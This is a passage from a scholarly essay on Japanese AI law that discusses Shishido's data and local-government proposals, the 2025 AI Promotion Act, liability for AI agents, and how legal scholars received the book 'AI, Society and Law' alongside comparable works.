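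His main complaint about Japan concerned data. He described the GDPR as a brake on the use of personal data, but noted that the European Union was also building an accelerator in the form of "data spaces", where trusted researchers could get access to large amounts of data under proper procedures. In his view, Japan had chosen a weak brake because people worried that a strong one would cause trouble. The authorities could still press it hard when they wanted to, which made it unpredictable. Japan had also not finished the legal framework for an accelerator. Companies in this position can offer the public little protection and are unsure what they are allowed to do.

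He returned to the problem in a written opinion of 12 November 2024, 宍戸 (2024), *第 8 回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見*, which warned a government reform council against making AI policy and data policy separately. On 4 December he told the privacy regulator's secretariat that organisations should be able to judge, and explain, whether a use of data mainly concerns the individual and needs their consent, or brings a collective benefit that could justify going ahead without it. He would keep individual involvement as the basic rule, but said the law should acknowledge the limits on what people can understand. This gives the organisation a lot of power, so his approach depends on someone outside being able to challenge its judgement.

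Shishido's main example of how AI could threaten rights was local government. Many Japanese municipalities are short of staff and want to use AI to help. In 2023 he worried that officials who didn't understand a system might give a benefit to one person and refuse it to another based only on the AI's output, treating it as an oracle. Residents who want to appeal such a decision need a reason that someone can examine.

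He wanted officials to begin with what residents need. They might ask what is likely to happen to a family in three months or three years, what support would help, and which parts of the work they lack the staff or information to do. He thought they should look for AI to fill the gap only after that. In an opinion of November 2024, he called rules for the use of AI across national and local government an urgent task. He linked them to Japan's hopes of joining the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan signed the convention in February 2025 but had not ratified it by August 2026.

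Shishido also wanted to preserve human contact. He argued that even if AI makes a preliminary decision and the payment is digital, someone must be able to confirm that the account holder exists and is the person the authority has in mind, though he said a telephone call might be enough. Toriumi was less convinced that people need other people for this. He noted that travellers happily let machines check their faces at the border because they trust the result. Shishido partly agreed, and said some patients might rather show their bodies to an AI than to a doctor. He still thought people might need a human at the end of the process in some matters, but did not settle which ones.

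### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act is the first major legislative test of these views. One Asia Lawyers (2026) explain in *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI Legislation") that it has 28 articles and no penalties. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Under Article 7, businesses must try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government is to study cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and to give guidance or advice in response.

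The Act is compatible with the premise that AI is a tool. It defines AI technology by its ability to replace human functions such as inference and judgement, but places responsibilities only on public bodies, research institutions, businesses and citizens. It does not specify who must compensate a victim.

Shishido contributed to the preparations as an outside expert. On 23 August 2024 he submitted an opinion on AI risks and institutional responses, 宍戸 (2024), *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見*. The December 2024 list of members of the government's AI panel, whose interim report led to the bill, does not include him.

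Shishido was sceptical of a single "AI law". He argued that Japan had too little experience of using AI and discovering its problems, so a general statute would probably regulate too much or too little. He preferred to anticipate specific risks and divide duties among developers, providers and users. Ministries could often do this by revising the laws for their own sectors, with additional rules for risks common to many uses. He thought users should act responsibly towards other people when using AI, and face civil or criminal liability where necessary. He also disputed that binding law always harms innovation, since vague guidelines can create uncertainty too.

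The Act partly matches this advice. It leaves existing statutes in place and creates a headquarters led by the prime minister, much like the central coordinating body he had requested. But Article 7 groups developers, providers and business users together, so the Act does not divide their duties as he wanted. It also lacks the audits he had suggested for providers of general-purpose AI. The panel also heard from other people, so the similarities do not prove that he influenced the bill.

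The government's non-binding AI Guidelines for Business set out more detailed duties for each group. Two of Shishido's co-editors, Ohya (as acting chair) and Kozuka, attended a meeting of the communications ministry's AI governance panel in December 2025, according to 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 28回）議事概要* (2025).

Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that such guidelines work well in Japan because companies fear damage to their reputation, loss of government support or stricter rules later. She acknowledges that this depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if companies don't behave responsibly. Voluntary compliance is a weaker guarantee of freedom and fairness than a right that someone can enforce in court.

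### AI agents

AI agents are harder to treat as tools than the systems the editors discussed between 2018 and 2020. They can plan a task, use other software and remember earlier steps, so a person may set a goal and see only the result. PwC (2026) applies METI's category of substitutive AI to businesses that use such agents. In July 2026 the government adopted a second AI Basic Plan because agents were progressing rapidly. One Asia Lawyers report that the government promised to review the AI Promotion Act continuously and to work further on who is responsible when AI causes harm.

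An AI agent is still legally a tool because nobody has given it legal personhood. Shishido attended the METI study group's meetings while it worked on this approach. At the first meeting, in August 2025, a participant described the aim as applying concepts such as negligence and causation to AI without changing them. In January 2026, a member suggested a name for substitutive AI that would emphasise people's acceptance of its "autonomous judgment". METI did not identify the speakers, so neither remark is evidence of Shishido's own opinion. But the remarks suggest that lawyers can call an AI's judgement autonomous and still look for a responsible human.

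Agency law could help with chains of delegation, which JIPDEC identifies as one of the problems that AI agents raise. For instance, a company's purchasing agent might pass a search for suppliers to another firm's agent, which then chooses a fraudulent seller. Under Article 104 of the Civil Code, an agent appointed by a principal can normally appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's permission or for an unavoidable reason. Lawmakers could adapt this rule so that companies must decide in advance whether their AI may delegate. This would help with contracts, but much less with harm to strangers who never dealt with the company or its agent.

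Ohya's picture of the human as a manager fits agents better than that of someone using a tool. A manager can be at fault for setting a bad goal, giving an agent too much access or ignoring warning signs, even without making the harmful decision. But an agent may do more work in an hour than its manager could check in a week. Yoshinaga suggests reviving the principle of controllability from Japan's 2017 draft guidelines on AI development, under which developers should consider whether people can control their systems. Shishido's condition needs something like this, because holding a human responsible for an agent's mistakes doesn't give that human the ability to stop it.

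## How Japanese legal scholars received and used the book

Legal scholars have shown little visible reaction to *AI, Society and Law*. Web searches turn up no signed review, but they miss Yuhikaku's own magazine and most of the printed law journals where a review would be most likely to appear. Shishido described the book in 2021, but he co-edited it, so his account doesn't show how other scholars received it.

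### Reviews

The nearest candidate for a review of the book is Narihara (2020), a short item in issue 8 of the *Journal of Law and Information System*, which went online on 30 November 2020, three months after the book came out. According to the journal's contents list, the issue closes with a lecture, a book review and society news, but the list gives no titles for them. Narihara's item is probably the review, because it starts on page 109 and takes up two pages at most, while Kato (2020) fills the last ten pages, where society news would normally go. The journal does review edited collections, such as Mizutani's volume on media and information law in May 2023. But the online record doesn't identify the book Narihara reviewed, so his item can't count as a review of this one.

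Even a favourable notice from Narihara, an information lawyer at Kyushu University, would be fairly weak evidence, because he and Ohya had co-edited another book on AI that February. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field. Akemi Yokota, who reviewed Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's "AI and the Constitution" in 2019, had contributed a chapter to Shishido's "Robots, AI and Law". But her review is 19 pages long, so readers can judge her reasoning for themselves.

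Other books on the subject did receive reviews. Ikeda (2021) wrote four pages on the enlarged edition of Susumu Hirano's "Robot Law" for an Osaka University journal. Mihoko Sumida of Hitotsubashi University reports that "Introduction to Legal Innovation", which she edited with Felix Steffek of Cambridge in 2022, received many reviews. That book also prints conversations between experts, taken from an online course with about 100 students. Kozuka joined two of the sessions. The dialogue format therefore doesn't necessarily deter reviewers. Perhaps many lawyers had already read the roundtables in *Ronkyū Jurist*, so journals saw little need to review the book.

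### Later scholarship and library copies

A later article that disputed or built on one of the chapters would be good evidence of use. The 2022 special issue on AI and civil law is a natural place to look, since its seven articles cover persons, contracts and torts. Five deal with problems connected to AI's autonomy and two with its ability to tailor offers to individuals. In his introduction, Suizu mentions that many books and articles on AI and law have appeared, but he names none of the books and refers only to two special issues that the same journal published in 2019, on criminal law and intellectual property. Introductions of this kind seldom cite much, so the omission is little help in judging whether the seven contributors used the roundtables.

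Sumida's project on legal systems and AI, which ran from January 2020 to December 2023, comes closer to the book's question. In her final report, *法制度と人工知能* ("Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence"), she writes that Japanese scholars had eagerly studied how other countries regulate new technology, but that nobody had studied in theoretical depth how law itself should adapt to the changes technology brings.

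Sumida probably wasn't judging the book, although her statement, taken literally, would be a harsh verdict on a book whose subtitle asks about a paradigm shift. She was explaining why she had started the project, which began seven months before the book came out. She doesn't mention the book when describing the project's background or its experiments. A reader could also admire the roundtables and still think that they fell short of a deep theoretical study, which is hard to produce in conversation.

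Unlike Shishido, who prefers to find out first what existing law can handle, she wanted a "legal innovation" that went beyond interpreting current statutes and borrowing solutions from abroad. The project also concentrated on whether machines could take over part of a judge's work, a subject that appears in none of the book's ten chapter titles. For one experiment, 41 legal experts labelled 3,477 Japanese judgments containing 7,978 tort claims over matters such as defamation and privacy. The researchers used the labelled judgments to develop models that predict a dispute's outcome and identify the grounds for it.

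Sumida's work overlaps most with the seventh chapter, on whether AI will replace labour. Her team held workshops on the future of work and labour law in Tokyo in early 2020 and in Cambridge in 2023, and turned the resulting scenarios into two animated films. The team then surveyed 1,200 members of the Japanese public who had watched the first film. Her account of this work doesn't refer to the chapter either.

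The National Diet Library's *AI and Society in Perspective* (2025) comes from the library's research bureau, which serves Japan's parliament. A citation of the book there would be notable because of the report's readers, but the report's catalogue entry has no references, so it is not evidence of whether the report cites the book.

Citations alone would be weaker evidence than discussion of the book, and they are unusually hard to count in this case. A scholar citing the roundtable on smart contracts could cite the journal instalment from before August 2020 and never mention the book. Japanese legal writers also tend to cite a roundtable by speaker, so a footnote to a guest's remark about blockchain would show that the writer found the remark useful, but not that they were interested in the editors' conclusions.

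In a Kyushu University seminar on information technology and law, Narihara and Nishimura recommended Shishido's earlier collection, "Robots, AI and Law", to their students. This is a sign that lecturers use his work on the subject, though not necessarily the 2020 book.

As of 21 September 2025, CiNii listed 232 libraries holding the book, which puts it within reach of students at many Japanese universities. This count can't support any claim about the book's influence, because university libraries routinely buy many books from the main law publishers and the catalogue doesn't show how often a copy is used.

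### Yamamoto's constitutional argument

Because *AI, Society and Law* drew so little direct reaction, the other Japanese books of the period give a better idea of what it added. Yamamoto's "AI and the Constitution" is the most useful comparison, because Yokota explains its argument in detail and records other scholars' objections. Yokota called Yamamoto's book a specialist work "in the skin" of one for general readers.

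Yamamoto argued that a constitution both restrains the state and obliges it to protect constitutional principles in the market, which makes a private company's use of AI a constitutional matter. He wanted to correct the popular belief that a constitution only restrains the state. Each chapter opens with an imaginary case. The first, about a job seeker, leads to his central objection to profiling.

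A profiling system finds patterns in data about large numbers of people and applies them to one person, for example to predict how well an applicant would do a job. The prediction is really about a group of people who share certain attributes. Yamamoto thinks this conflicts with the constitutional principle of respect for the individual. He sees the core of that principle as people's right not to be treated merely as members of a group, together with their freedom to plan their own lives. A rejected applicant may never learn why and so be unable to respond to the assessment. If other employers rely on similar predictions, the same person could be turned away repeatedly, a condition Yamamoto calls a "virtual slum".

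Collecting more data can improve the predictions, but that data may include someone's genes, which they can't change, or mistakes they have tried to leave behind. An actuary could call a prediction fair because it matches the risk, while a constitutional lawyer could object that nobody chooses their genes. If people can withhold their data, a system can overlook those who are missing from it. Yamamoto's example is an American survey that used smartphone location data to find roads in need of repair. The data over-represented residents of richer areas and under-represented those of poorer areas.

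Yamamoto also derives a rule from these principles to stop businesses from getting around the consent requirement for sensitive information by inferring it from other data. He draws on a 1964 Tokyo District Court ruling about Yukio Mishima's novel *After the Banquet*. The ruling extended privacy protection to statements that readers were likely to take for facts about someone's private life. Yamamoto argues that an accurate AI prediction of sensitive information should count as acquiring it, and so require consent in advance, if people would probably take the prediction for fact.

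In a discussion organised by legal field, a labour lawyer would start from the rules on hiring, which give Japanese employers wide freedom to choose, and might conclude that the rejected applicant has little to complain about under existing law. Yamamoto's method makes it easier to say what is wrong with that result, but the labour lawyer's is better for identifying which rule would have to change and what else the change would affect.

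The two books also cover different subjects. Yamamoto's contributors wrote about democracy, elections, courts and criminal justice. Judging by its chapter titles, *AI, Society and Law* mostly covers commercial and professional life, which is a little surprising for a project led by a constitutional lawyer. His co-editors' interests and the guests Satoh could invite may partly explain this.

### What Yamamoto's critics said

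Yokota discussed "AI and the Constitution" with a study group of political scientists and scholars of public administration and administrative law. Several members were unconvinced, and their doubts are also relevant to the roundtables.

One doubt was that when a statute fixes both the conditions and the result of a decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, a machine that handles every application in the same impersonal way might be less arbitrary than an official. Yokota replied that some circumstances are hard to express as numbers, and that an official may have a duty to consider them. She expected the reply that AI could learn to consider them too, but thought it could still miss people who barely appear in the data. The same doubt applies to Shishido's later worry about officials who treat AI as an oracle, because the realistic alternative may be a prejudiced official.

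Yokota also raised a practical problem with explanations. Even if a supplier explains its system well enough for the official who uses it, the official might still be unable to explain the decision to the applicant, who then faces two black boxes.

She also asked what the European right not to be subject to a purely automated decision is meant to achieve. It could make clear who is responsible, ensure that people can understand the decision, or express a belief that humans should be judged by humans. The answer affects what a human reviewer has to do. A named official's signature may be enough to establish responsibility, but it doesn't help people understand the decision unless the official can give reasons. Shishido's suggestion that some matters need a human at the end of the process would be easier to assess if he had said which aim he had in mind.

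The criticism that the book described an ideal troubled Yokota most. Its contributors worried that personalised news would destroy a public sphere in which citizens meet opposing views and change their minds. Members of the group doubted that real society worked this way, at least in Japan. Yokota conceded that many of the book's arguments and examples assumed an American setting and owed much to American constitutional theory.

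Yokota found her answer in the chapter by Fumiko Kudō, who accepts that the self-determining individual is partly a fiction. Kudō argues that this is a reason to build institutions that support self-determination, because it doesn't arise naturally. Yokota also noticed that the sceptics' own discussion often ended in questions of value. For example, they discussed a television programme whose AI found that women's bonuses rose with the number of love hotels. Nobody could explain the correlation, but one participant pointed out that whether women's bonuses ought to rise was still a question of values.

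*AI, Society and Law* is harder to criticise as idealistic, because a discussion of medical liability or copyright can start from rules that Japanese courts already apply. Its weakness is probably that its speakers, unlike Yamamoto's contributors, had no common set of principles to argue from. They could favour wider sharing of data in medicine and tighter control by creators in copyright, and the roundtable format would not require them to reconcile the two.

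### Two philosophical collections

Ohya was involved in two other collections that came out within months of the book. Inaba, Ohya and colleagues (2020) published *人工知能と人間・社会* ("Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society") in February. Narihara, one of its six editors, says it is about how humans and society will change as AI develops, and how they should live with it. Its nine chapters go well beyond law. One is about whether people and AI can build intimate relationships, and another is about what moral capacities AI would need for its rule over people to be legitimate.

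That last question hardly arises for someone who accepts Shishido's premise that AI is a tool, because a tool doesn't rule anyone. The February book is therefore a better place to look for a challenge to that premise, though it is less likely to help a hospital's lawyer decide who should pay for a missed diagnosis.

Usami (2020), a legal philosopher at Kyoto University, edited *AIで変わる法と社会* ("Law and Society Changed by AI"), which Iwanami Shoten published in September. At 158 pages, it is less than half the length of *AI, Society and Law*, and it starts with the history of AI for readers who don't know it. It covers concepts such as mind, autonomy, justice and responsibility. Narihara writes about the autonomy of both individuals and AI, and Ohya writes about AI's fallibility and vulnerability.

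In an essay on autonomy, a writer can follow the idea across areas of law and ask whether a rejected job applicant, a patient who agrees to treatment on an AI's advice and a customer facing a personalised sales pitch have all lost the same thing. Readers of *AI, Society and Law* would have to assemble an answer from the chapters on labour, medicine and contracts, with some help from the seven-page index. They would get more detail about each situation but less help in deciding what the three have in common.

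Ohya worked on all three of these 2020 books, so they don't represent rival schools. He could pursue a philosophical question at length in an essay and discuss practical problems with Shishido, Kozuka and Satoh in the roundtables. Kozuka could also argue at length in his own "Law in the Age of AI", a pocket-sized book with eight pages of references that came out in November 2019, while the series was still running.
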